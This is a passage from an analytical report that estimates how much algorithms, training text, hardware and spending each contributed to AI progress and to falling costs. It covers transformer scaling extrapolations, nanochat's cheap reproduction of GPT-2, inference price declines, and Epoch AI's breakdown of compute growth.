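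### How far can the lines be extended?

The largest LSTM in these experiments took about 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slopes can change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two slopes by 25% while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations to its measured value. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they also let the lines shift at 10¹⁶ operations, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is a fairer measure of the uncertainty, because the wider one includes lines that don't match the measurements.

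The answer also depends on which model's computing is held fixed. According to the fitted lines, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much computing to match a 2017-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the LSTM is trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations instead, the same kind of transformer can match it with about 1/230 as many. The gain is larger in the first comparison because it grows with scale, and the LSTM there is trained at a much larger scale. The total of 3,360 uses the figure from the first comparison.

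Tuning adds more uncertainty because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. When they removed dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap further. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably have a greater advantage on longer texts.

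Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models give a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that found larger gains, of 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. In both papers, the gain grew with the computing budget. A 7-fold gain would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and increase the share that comes from scale-dependent changes.

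### Progress depends on the starting point

When the gains from an algorithm depend on scale, progress can appear steady even if nobody is inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more computing each time. The developer's gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

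The slopes explain the 63%. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows roughly with the cube root of the transformer's computing. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage would have grown about 1.6-fold a year. A researcher who fits a time trend to such models would count this growth as algorithmic progress, although the only new idea was the original switch to transformers.

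*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, therefore separates the transformer and the Chinchilla rule from everything else. It estimates that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 have probably produced less than a 10-fold gain, or about 30% a year. The estimate is a rough guess, and the writer disclaims expertise, but it is consistent with the small gains in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

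How much progress would there have been with a fixed budget? *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the most extreme possibility with a simple formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computing:

ability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10 and A is 100, ability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but raising T to 100 instead increases ability to 10,000. If ability worked this way, better algorithms would soon stop helping once computing stopped growing.

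In an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, the total gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold. Forethought used those results to estimate that the gain would have been 155-fold, about half as much on a log scale, if budgets had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of that smaller gain came from the switch to transformers. Neither figure accounts for what researchers would have invented if they had expected budgets to stay fixed. They might have looked harder for methods that help small models.

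### Better text or better models?

Developers can also save computing by training on better text. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this but estimated from other studies that better text gives at most a threefold gain. One of those studies claims a tenfold gain for its own collection of text.

An experiment published in September 2026 separated the effects of algorithms and data by pairing old and new models with old and new text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published model recipe, meaning the design and training settings, and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger part of the web, and its developers trained a classifier to find the pages most likely to improve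 a model.

The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipes and text, on budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. They couldn't use loss to compare models trained on different text, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, better text gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

Here too, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total. It gives 44-fold, but when the researchers changed both, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over the six years.

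The researchers nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations and found that a model in which each recipe and each text collection adds a fixed number of points accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. This is weak evidence against an overlap, because the 15-fold total depends on one combination, the newest recipe with the newest text collection, which can fall well short of the model's prediction even if the other 48 fit well.

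The overlap makes it harder to say how much of the gain came from text. If the 12.0-fold gain from text and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes are both measured from the 2019 recipe and text, text accounts for 92% of the total gain on a log scale when it changes first and 52% when it changes second. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley's method does, gives text a factor of 7.0 and recipes 2.1, so text's share is 72%.

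The researchers give several reasons why this share might not apply to large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text harms it more. A large model can learn from a wider range of text, and if developers filter too strictly, it has to train on the same pages many times. Forethought mentions a paper which claims that, with enough computing, it is best not to filter at all. Better training recipes may be more valuable at large scale because many of them keep big training runs stable or make them affordable, which small runs hardly need.

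The choice of tests also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes research papers, computer code and patents, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText. The tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so much of what the Pile contains probably doesn't help models answer them. The researchers also tuned little besides the size of the parameter adjustments, and they expect the uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars indicate.

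For similar reasons, one can't apply the 72% to Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain. They measured how well models predict text from Wikipedia and an older standard collection, and training on text that improves exam scores may improve those predictions much less. In their equation, more efficient use of text accounts for most of the algorithmic gain, but Anson Ho cautions that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse this result.

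The experiment left out synthetic text, which AI models write for other models to learn from. In distillation, a related method, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT and took 3% as much computing to train, not counting the computing used to train BERT itself. Counting only the small model's training therefore gives a very large gain, part of which comes from computing already used to train the larger model.

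### Which rate applies to whom?

The estimates tend to rise with the amount of computing and with the range of improvements they include:

| Estimate | Improvements included | Training operations | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Mainly model design | 10¹⁶ | 1.3 |
| Crossing experiment, 2019 to 2025 | Recipes and text | up to 10¹⁹ | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | Mainly model design | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.1 |
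| Ho and colleagues | Recipes and text | As in released models | 2.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on one test | As in released models | 3.5 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Recipes, text and some post-training | As in released models | 6 |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | As in released models | 10 |

For basic training on text up to 2023, the best-supported gain is 2- to 3-fold a year for developers whose budgets grew with the trend. An extrapolated experiment and a statistical fit both give rates in this range, and they have different main weaknesses. The rates of 3.5- and 6-fold come from more recent models and broader tests of ability. Part of those gains may come from training aimed at the tests themselves, which would make progress look faster than it is. The 10-fold rate is an informed guess.

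A developer with a fixed budget would have gained much less, perhaps 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year. On a log scale, between half and two thirds of the gain in basic training seems to have required larger budgets, though both figures come from versions of the same extrapolation. Better training text probably contributed more than half of the gain for small models on simple exams, but no public experiment has measured its share for the largest models.

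## How much of the falling cost of training and running a model is due to hardware?

Hardware accounts for slightly under 30% of the fall since 2019 in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, measured on a log scale. Its share of the recent fall in the price of running a model of given ability is lower, about 10 to 20%. For energy, the published figures imply that hardware's share is anywhere from almost nothing to 61%. The total gains come from comparing the whole cost of a result, in dollars or energy, at two dates, so they are better known than how much each source contributed.

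### Training GPT-2 again

GPT-2 is a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has been trying to match it as cheaply as possible with nanochat, his free program for training small language models. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, he estimates that OpenAI's training run cost $43,000, for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors at $8 an hour each. On 29 January 2026, a nanochat run trained a slightly better model in 3.04 hours on eight H100 GPUs. At nanochat's listed rental price of about $3 per GPU-hour, that run cost $73, about 590 times less, which is equivalent to a 2.5-fold fall each year.

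"Better" means a higher score on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 and the January model scored 0.2585.

The cost of a training run can be written as

cost = peak operations rented ÷ peak operations per dollar

Peak operations rented are the operations the chips could have performed in the time the developer paid for them. Faster or cheaper chips let the developer rent more of these operations per dollar, while better software, algorithms and text reduce how many it has to rent.

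The share of the falling cost due to hardware depends on what $8 an hour bought in 2019. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes the machines as 32 "chips", but $8 was the price of a board with four chips. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU*, a product page archived in 2020, lists one TPU v3 device at 420 teraflops for $8 an hour, while Google Cloud's *TPU v3* gives 123 teraflops for a single chip, which has two cores. Sverdlik's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* (2019) reports that 32 cores cost $32 an hour, so $8 paid for eight cores, or four chips. Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) reports that GPT-2 used 256 cores, or 32 boards, at $256 an hour.

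People confused these units from the start. In sharemywin's forum thread *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?*, a commenter quotes an early estimate of $2,048 an hour, based on 256 units at $8 an hour each, and then the correction to 32 units. Synced found a similar mistake in a widely shared estimate for another model, XLNet. That estimate used the price of a board for every chip and came to $245,000, when the correct figure was about $61,000.

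The H100's peak is 990 teraflops in BF16, a format that the TPU v3 also uses. The two readings of "32 TPU v3" give very different results:

| | $8 buys one chip (wrong) | $8 buys a four-chip board (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Teraflops per dollar an hour, 2019 | 15 | 52.5 |
| Teraflops per dollar an hour, 2026 | 330 | 330 |
| Gain from hardware | 21 | 6.3 |
| Gain from everything else | 27 | 94 |
| Hardware's log share | 48% | 29% |

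Hardware thus became about 6 times cheaper for the same peak speed, and nanochat needed about 94 times less hardware. The board's speed is slightly uncertain, since four chips at 123 teraflops each make 492 teraflops, not 420. Using 492 lowers the hardware gain to 5.4 times.

The factor of 6.3 is equivalent to a gain of 30% a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the long-run trend in hardware performance per dollar. Because the factor is based on rental prices, it also includes any change in the cloud companies' profit margins. Interruptible rentals, which the cloud company can end at any time, give nearly the same factor, because they cost 70% less than the normal price for the TPU board and Karpathy puts the discount for H100s at about the same level. But a customer who committed to a TPU for three years paid 55% less than the list price, and against that price the hardware gain would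 be only a factor of 2.8.

The 168-hour training time is the least well-supported number. Synced noted in June 2019 that OpenAI had not specified how long the training took, and Karpathy's sources for the cost are a Reddit thread and a model description. If OpenAI needed only half a week, the gain from everything other than hardware falls from 94-fold to 47-fold. The hardware gain stays at 6.3-fold, and its share of the total gain on a log scale rises only to 32%. Neither the $43,000 nor the $73 includes the cost of experiments before the final run.

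### What the factor of 94 contains

Part of the factor of 94 could come from using a larger fraction of the hardware's peak speed. The January run performed 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10,949 seconds, half of what eight H100s could do in that time. OpenAI rented hardware capable of about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations at peak speed, but the fraction it used is unknown. If OpenAI used a quarter, software doubled utilisation and the number of operations needed fell 47-fold. The log shares would then be 29% for hardware, 11% for utilisation, and 60% for algorithms and text. If OpenAI also used half, the whole factor of 94 came from algorithms and text.

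A 47-fold fall over seven years averages 1.7-fold a year. That is close to the 1.6-fold a year measured in the experiment that paired old and new recipes with old and new text. The training budgets in that experiment were similarly small.

Karpathy's program, nanochat, differs from GPT-2's in many ways. It uses a newer optimiser called Muon. In three of every four layers, each token can draw on only the previous 1,024 tokens, which saves computing. The model also has about 150 million extra parameters that it looks up in a table, so they need almost no arithmetic. Some of these gains depend on the chip, since nanochat uses FlashAttention-3, which runs only on the H100's generation, and uses a substitute on other GPUs. Nobody has run the 2026 program on the 2019 machines, so the hardware's contribution can't be averaged over both orders of upgrading, hardware first and software first.

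Later records on the same eight H100s show the effect of smaller sets of changes:

| Date (2026) | Main change | Hours | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point | 3.04 | | |
| 2 February | FP8 arithmetic | 2.91 | 1.04 | 8% |
| 5 February | Larger batches | 2.76 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 3 March | New training text | 2.02 | 1.37 | 60% |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 | 1.12 | 22% |

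The cost fell from $73 to $43 in less than six weeks without a change of chip. This makes the total gain since 2019 about 1,000-fold and reduces hardware's share to 27%. The software directory RepoPilot lists a further record of 1.65 hours on 14 March.

The largest gain came from replacing FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages, with NVIDIA's ClimbMix. Karpathy had already tried three other collections, all with worse results. The ClimbMix run also used a network with 24 layers instead of 26, so the 1.37 doesn't measure the effect of the text alone. But the better text may have saved time by allowing a smaller network to reach the same score.

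A batch is the text that the program processes before each adjustment of the parameters. The old batch size of about half a million tokens had worked well for a 12-layer model, but Karpathy found that the 26-layer model did better with a million. The AI agent also ran its experiments on a 12-layer model, but its improvements carried over to 24 layers.

Gains of a few percent are uncertain because CORE scores vary between identical runs. Karpathy trained the ClimbMix model seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven scores were below GPT-2's, although the average was slightly above it.

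The FP8 record shows a problem with using peak speed to separate hardware's share of the cost reduction from everything else's. The H100's peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, so counting the February run at the FP8 peak raises the hardware gain from 6.3 to 12.6 and lowers the gain from everything else from 94 to 49. Hardware's log share rises from 29% to 39%, although switching to FP8 saved only about three dollars. Training steps were faster, but not twice as fast, and each was slightly less effective. The January run gives a fairer split because it used the same number format as the 2019 machines.

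CORE also favours the newer program. Karpathy chose the training text and settings to reach a particular CORE score quickly, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 years before CORE existed. Models trained on educational text may match GPT-2 on tests and still be worse at other tasks, such as continuing a story.

### The price of running a model

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of the falling cost of running a trained model. It multiplies archived prices per token, from April 2024 to November 2025, by the number of tokens each model used on a test. Counting tokens matters because newer models often reason at length before they answer, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per question.

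The researchers fitted an equation to the results for each test:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) − c × t

Here s is the model's score as a fraction, t is the time in years, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the data. For a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^c each year. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

To separate the effects of technology and competition on prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host. Hosts compete for customers, so the price should stay close to the cost of the GPUs. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. They divided the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest to algorithms.

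The table shows this calculation for GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and for a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. The competition factor is the ratio of the first two rows.

| Factor per year | GPQA-Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
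| Algorithms (the residual) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Gundlach and colleagues' hardware factor is slightly too high. They assume that the cost of a given amount of performance falls 30% a year, which gives a factor of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. But their source, Epoch AI, reports that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. With this correction, algorithms contribute a factor of about 3.5 or 3.6 a year. Hardware's share of the total fall in price, measured on a log scale, drops from 21% to 16% for GPQA-Diamond and from 15% to 11% for the mock AIME.

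Both tests give a residual of about 3-fold a year, but with wide 90% confidence intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA-Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for the mock AIME. The choice of models matters even more. When the researchers included every open model, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Hardware prices fell faster than that, so the residual would imply that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers also optimise models for speed and for abilities the test doesn't measure. This is a reasonable defence of using the best models, but it means that the result applies to customers who always switch to the best offer.

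The rate of price decline also depends on a model's ability. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest.

The residual could include several things other than better algorithms. Hosts may have written faster programs, switched to fewer bits per number, or served more users at once. They may also have cut their margins, since an open model's price stays close to cost only if competition was equally strong throughout the period. The hardware factor is a long-run trend from another dataset, so if GPU rental prices fell faster than usual in these 20 months, the extra fall counts as algorithmic progress. A developer can also spend more on training by training a smaller model for longer, which makes the model cheaper to run and lowers the price customers pay for each answer.

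Gundlach and colleagues note that their 3-fold gain is similar to the 3.1-fold gain from better models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues found in a study of energy efficiency. But the 3.1-fold gain covers two years, or only about 1.8-fold a year, and it measures the number of correct answers rather than the cost of a given score.

For customers who always want the best model available, however, the price of running it on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

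### Energy per Gemini prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. They attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier, and give no separate factor for chips. The two factors multiply to about 32, which leaves almost nothing for newer chips or better cooling.

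Elsworth and colleagues mention Google's own chips among the reasons for the fall. Any gain from newer chips must therefore be either very small or part of the 23-fold reduction. Their emissions figures are consistent with either. The emissions from making and maintaining the machines fell 36-fold per prompt, mainly because each prompt needed less machine time. Energy per prompt fell by nearly the same factor, so the machines used about as much power per hour as before while handling far more prompts. Either a smaller model or a faster chip would have this effect.

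By Rahman's figure, leading AI chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. As a rough upper estimate, replacing every chip in Google's data centres with one that was 40% more efficient would account for about 10% of a 33-fold gain on a log scale. The real share is probably lower, because companies replace chips gradually and AI chips used only 58% of the energy in May 2025. Ordinary processors and memory used 25%, and idle machines and data-centre overhead used most of the rest. AI chips that did the same work in the same time with half the energy would have cut the total by only 29%.

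The 33-fold fall doesn't describe a fixed task either. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model, rank the models by this average, and report the average for whichever model handles the middle prompt. They chose this median because a few very demanding prompts can distort an ordinary average, but it can change suddenly when users move between models.

Suppose a large model uses 5 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.2. If the large model's share of prompts falls from 51% to 49%, the median falls from 5 watt-hours to 0.2, a 25-fold improvement, while the average falls by only 4%. Elsworth and colleagues don't report how much of the factor of 23 came from such a shift, though they list smaller models such as Gemini Flash among the sources of savings. Those models are trained using larger ones, and the energy figures exclude training.

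### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) used about a million real chat and reasoning questions and two standard exams to test models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. They define intelligence per watt as the share of questions a model answers successfully divided by the average power the chip uses. A chat answer counts as successful if an AI judge considers it at least as good as a much larger model's answer.

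For each year, they paired one of the best small models with a chip:

| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Success rate per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

The last column of the table rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to hardware, so hardware accounts for 32% of the increase on a log scale. The factor of 3.1 is the rise in the success rate. The factor of 1.7 is the fall in average power, from about 293 watts in 2023 to 171 watts in 2025, calculated by dividing the success rates by the last column. The method therefore attributes the whole change in accuracy to the model and the whole change in power to the chip.

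Power alone is a poor measure of cost because it ignores time. A chip that draws 100 watts for 10 seconds and one that draws 50 watts for 20 seconds both use 1,000 joules to answer a question, but the slower chip has twice the intelligence per watt. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also measured success per joule, which rose 18-fold. Models again account for a factor of about 3, but hardware's factor rises to 5.9 and its log share to 61%. If the same pairs underlie both results, the extra factor of 3.4 is the reduction in time per answer.

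Some of that time saving probably comes from the models. These tests ran one reply at a time, so their speed depended mostly on memory bandwidth. The M4 Max reads 546 billion bytes per second, the lowest rate among the chips chosen for the main study, so it should generate text no faster than the old Quadro if both run the same model. A model that uses fewer parameters for each token, or gives shorter answers, would save time on any chip.

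The 1.7-fold reduction in power from hardware took about five years of chip development. The Quadro represents 2023, but its data sheet is from March 2019, and the M4 Max came out in 2024. The power measurements also differ, because the researchers counted only the part of the Apple chip that acts as a GPU, which may make the chip look more efficient than it is.

On the same models, NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPU achieved 1.4 times the M4 Max's success rate per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its success rate per joule. These figures show how much the choice of chip matters when the model stays the same, but they don't measure progress over time because both chips are current.

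### Why the hardware shares differ

| Case | Period | Total gain | Gain from hardware | Hardware's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training to GPT-2's level | 7 years | 590 | 6.3 | 29% |
| Price of a GPQA-Diamond score | 1 year | 5.3 | 1.3 | 16% |
| Price of a mock AIME score | 1 year | 11.7 | 1.3 | 11% |
| Energy per Gemini prompt | 1 year | 33 | not separated | probably below 10% |
| Success per watt | 2 years | 5.3 | 1.7 | 32% |
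| Success per joule | 2 years | 18 | 5.9 | 61% |

Hardware improved about 1.3-fold a year in both the training and price cases, though this rate was measured directly only for training. Hardware accounts for a smaller share of the fall in prices than of the fall in training cost because the other gains were larger for prices. Those gains were 1.9-fold a year for training GPT-2, compared with 4-fold for the price of a GPQA-Diamond score and 9-fold for the price of a mock AIME score.

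Companies have more ways to reduce the cost of running a model than the cost of training it. They can serve many users at once, replace a large model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, or accept a lower profit. Some of these savings happen only once. The price data also cover less than two years of a young market, so there is little reason to expect a 9-fold gain to continue for seven years.

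The high share for success per joule comes mainly from crediting the chip with all the time saved. The way the study measures models also raises the share. A success rate of 23.2% can rise at most 4.3-fold, to 100%, while the gain from hardware has no such limit. A model that gives equally good answers with a tenth of the computing would add nothing to the model's factor, and the energy it saved would count as a gain from hardware.

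The GPT-2 figure of just under 30% is the most reliable of these shares, because the target score is fixed and the hardware factor comes from listed prices and speeds. But it applies to a small model trained on eight GPUs in one machine. Developers of the largest models also pay for the networks that connect thousands of GPUs and for the time GPUs spend waiting for each other, so hardware's share of their cost decline could be quite different.

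## How do better chips, more chips and better algorithms add up?

By Dally's count, training a leading AI model took about ten million times as many operations in 2024 as in 2012. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally divides this growth into a factor of 5,000 from faster GPUs and a factor of 2,000 from using more of them. On a log scale, faster chips account for 53% of the growth and additional chips for 47%. Better algorithms add a further gain by getting more ability out of each operation.

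### Checking the ten-million-fold division

The count starts with AlexNet, which took about two weeks to train on two GPUs. The factor of 5,000 doesn't fit this comparison because it describes how fast the B200 runs finished models with 4-bit numbers and structured sparsity. The B200 also came out only in 2024, so developers must have trained most of that year's models on older chips. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic is about 250 times as fast as the K20X of 2012, which leaves a factor of 40,000 to explain.

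Dally's division also omits the length of the training run. If a 2024 model trained for 90 days, about 6.4 times as long as AlexNet, its developers needed roughly 6,200 times as many chips, or 12,000 GPUs. Faster chips would then account for 34% of the growth, additional chips for 54% and longer runs for 12%. This is only a rough illustration, because it ignores changes in utilisation and AlexNet's GPUs were a generation older than the K20X.

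Dally's growth rates for recent years are harder to accept. The slides give an average of 3.8-fold a year, with 3-fold before transformers and 40-fold since. UT Austin's *Trends in Deep Learning Hardware*, an abstract for one of Dally's talks, gives a current rate of 16-fold. Even at 16-fold a year, growth would exceed the whole ten-million-fold rise within six years, so the two higher rates can only describe a short burst or a few selected models.

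Epoch AI measured the parts separately. It fitted exponential trends to the chip speed, number of chips and training time of leading models since 2018:

| | Dally, growth per year | Epoch AI, growth per year | Epoch AI, 10th to 90th percentile | Epoch AI, log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.9 | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | not counted | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
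| All training computing | 3.8 | 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

Epoch AI's growth rates for the three factors multiply to only 3.6-fold a year because many models lack data on one of the factors. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct estimate of 4.17.

Epoch AI gives faster chips about half the share that Dally does. It also finds that chip speed grows 41% a year, slower than the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for new GPUs, probably because developers keep using chips for years after their release. If the data start in 2017 instead, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year, perhaps because the series then includes more models trained before tensor cores were common. If the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips has a share of 48%.

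Only 22 of the models had figures for utilisation. It rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would give it a log share of 7%. That share probably understates the contribution of software tuning, because programmers have to rewrite programs for each new chip just to keep utilisation from falling.

### How much of the growth is just higher spending?

People often use the word "compute" both for better hardware and for bigger budgets. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two with a simple chain:

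performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on a training run, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h, better algorithms improve f_a, and a bigger budget increases only i.

In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They report that operations per dollar doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 4. The operations needed for this accuracy halved every nine months, which gives a factor of 40. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 160, which explains most of the fall. Measured in logarithms, hardware accounts for 26% of the full 200-fold fall, close to its 29% share for the cost of matching GPT-2.

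Budgets for leading models grew. If training computing grows 4.17-fold a year and operations per dollar grow 1.3-fold, the rate found in the GPT-2 comparison, spending must grow 3.2-fold. Hardware accounts for 18% of the growth in training computing at that rate, and 24% at Pilz and colleagues' faster rate, which covers 2006 to 2021. Both shares are below the 27% for faster chips in Epoch AI's breakdown because newer chips also cost more.

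Training one model on thousands of GPUs takes software to divide the work and fast connections between the GPUs, as well as money. Developers can give each GPU different training text and have the GPUs exchange their adjustments to the model after every batch. For larger models, they also split individual matrices across GPUs and place different layers on different GPUs. NVIDIA's network switches add up the GPUs' results as they pass through, which Dally says halves the traffic. Some of the growth credited to spending therefore depended on better networks and software, though Dally doesn't estimate how much.

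### Adding the algorithms

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put all the parts into one formula:

effective computing after t years = (g_i × g_h × g_a)^t × C₀

C₀ is the starting amount, and the other three terms are the yearly growth factors of investment, hardware efficiency and algorithms. Effective computing is the number of operations that the old methods would have needed to get the same result.

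The table uses 3.2 for investment and 1.3 for hardware. Its low estimate for algorithms is the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the middle one is the statistical trend found by Ho and colleagues, and the high one is Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic gain per year | 2.1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| Growth in effective computing per year | 8.8 | 11 | 42 |
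| Log share of algorithms and text | 34% | 41% | 62% |
| Log share of cheaper hardware | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| Log share of higher spending | 54% | 48% | 31% |

If computing is split by chips instead of money, the shares in the middle column are 16% for faster chips, 24% for more chips and 19% for longer runs.

Algorithms contribute more than computing only in the high estimate, which is also the least certain. Anson Ho's 80% range of 2- to 50-fold a year would put algorithms' share between 33% and 73%. The three estimates also cover different years and different kinds of improvement.

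Hardware's share is small in every column, but its gains compound. Over twelve years, growth of 1.3-fold a year amounts to 23-fold, and doubling every two years amounts to 64-fold. Without that improvement, the same training run in 2024 would have cost 23 to 64 times as much.

### Dividing performance instead of computing

Log shares of effective computing don't directly measure how much each part improved the models. Ho and colleagues therefore applied Shapley's averaging to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They used their fitted equation to estimate how much perplexity would fall if only some of the factors changed. In the table, "scaling" means more parameters and more training text.

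| From | To | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 95% | 5% |

Across all the comparisons, scaling accounts for 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%. A simpler calculation compares a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with a million-fold rise in computing, which gives algorithms 42% of the total on a log scale. The Shapley shares for algorithms are mostly lower, partly because of which models are compared. For example, the 2018 transformer and GPT-2 are only about a year apart, so the time trend implies a gain from algorithms of less than threefold, while GPT-2 had many more parameters and much more training text.

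Ho and colleagues found that algorithms' share of the gains shrank over time, but they saw no slowdown in algorithmic progress. The share more likely shrank because spending on computing sped up. They also report that algorithms accounted for 25 to 70% of the gains in image recognition, based on the same method.

Mertens and colleagues attribute even more to scale. In their analysis, computing explains 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The computing used for the top models rose almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress produced a 7.5-fold gain.

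The 5,000-fold rise in computing is surprisingly large. The two periods are about 20 months apart, and at Epoch AI's rate computing would have grown only 11-fold in that time. On a log scale, the 7.5-fold gain makes up 19% of the combined gain if computing rose 5,000-fold, but 46% if it rose 11-fold. Much of scale's dominance in this result therefore comes from which models happened to top the test in each period.

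For small models, the same data show the opposite. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold. Added computing can't explain that drop, so it must come from shared methods, the developers' own techniques and features of individual models.

### Chips and algorithms shaped each other

Hardware and algorithms have influenced each other's development, although all these divisions treat them as separate causes. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

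Neural networks, for example, were held back by the lack of a fast enough chip. Dally points out that the main algorithms behind AlexNet, including the method for calculating gradients, date from the 1980s, and that large image collections existed by about 2009. AI researchers benefited from the K20X and its predecessors, which engineers had designed for graphics and scientific computing.

The transformer also suited GPUs. An LSTM must finish one token before starting the next, which leaves much of a parallel chip idle. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once, mostly by multiplying large matrices. Comparisons that count operations miss this advantage because it appears as higher utilisation or the ability to use more chips. Some of the apparent growth in computing is therefore due to the transformer's design.

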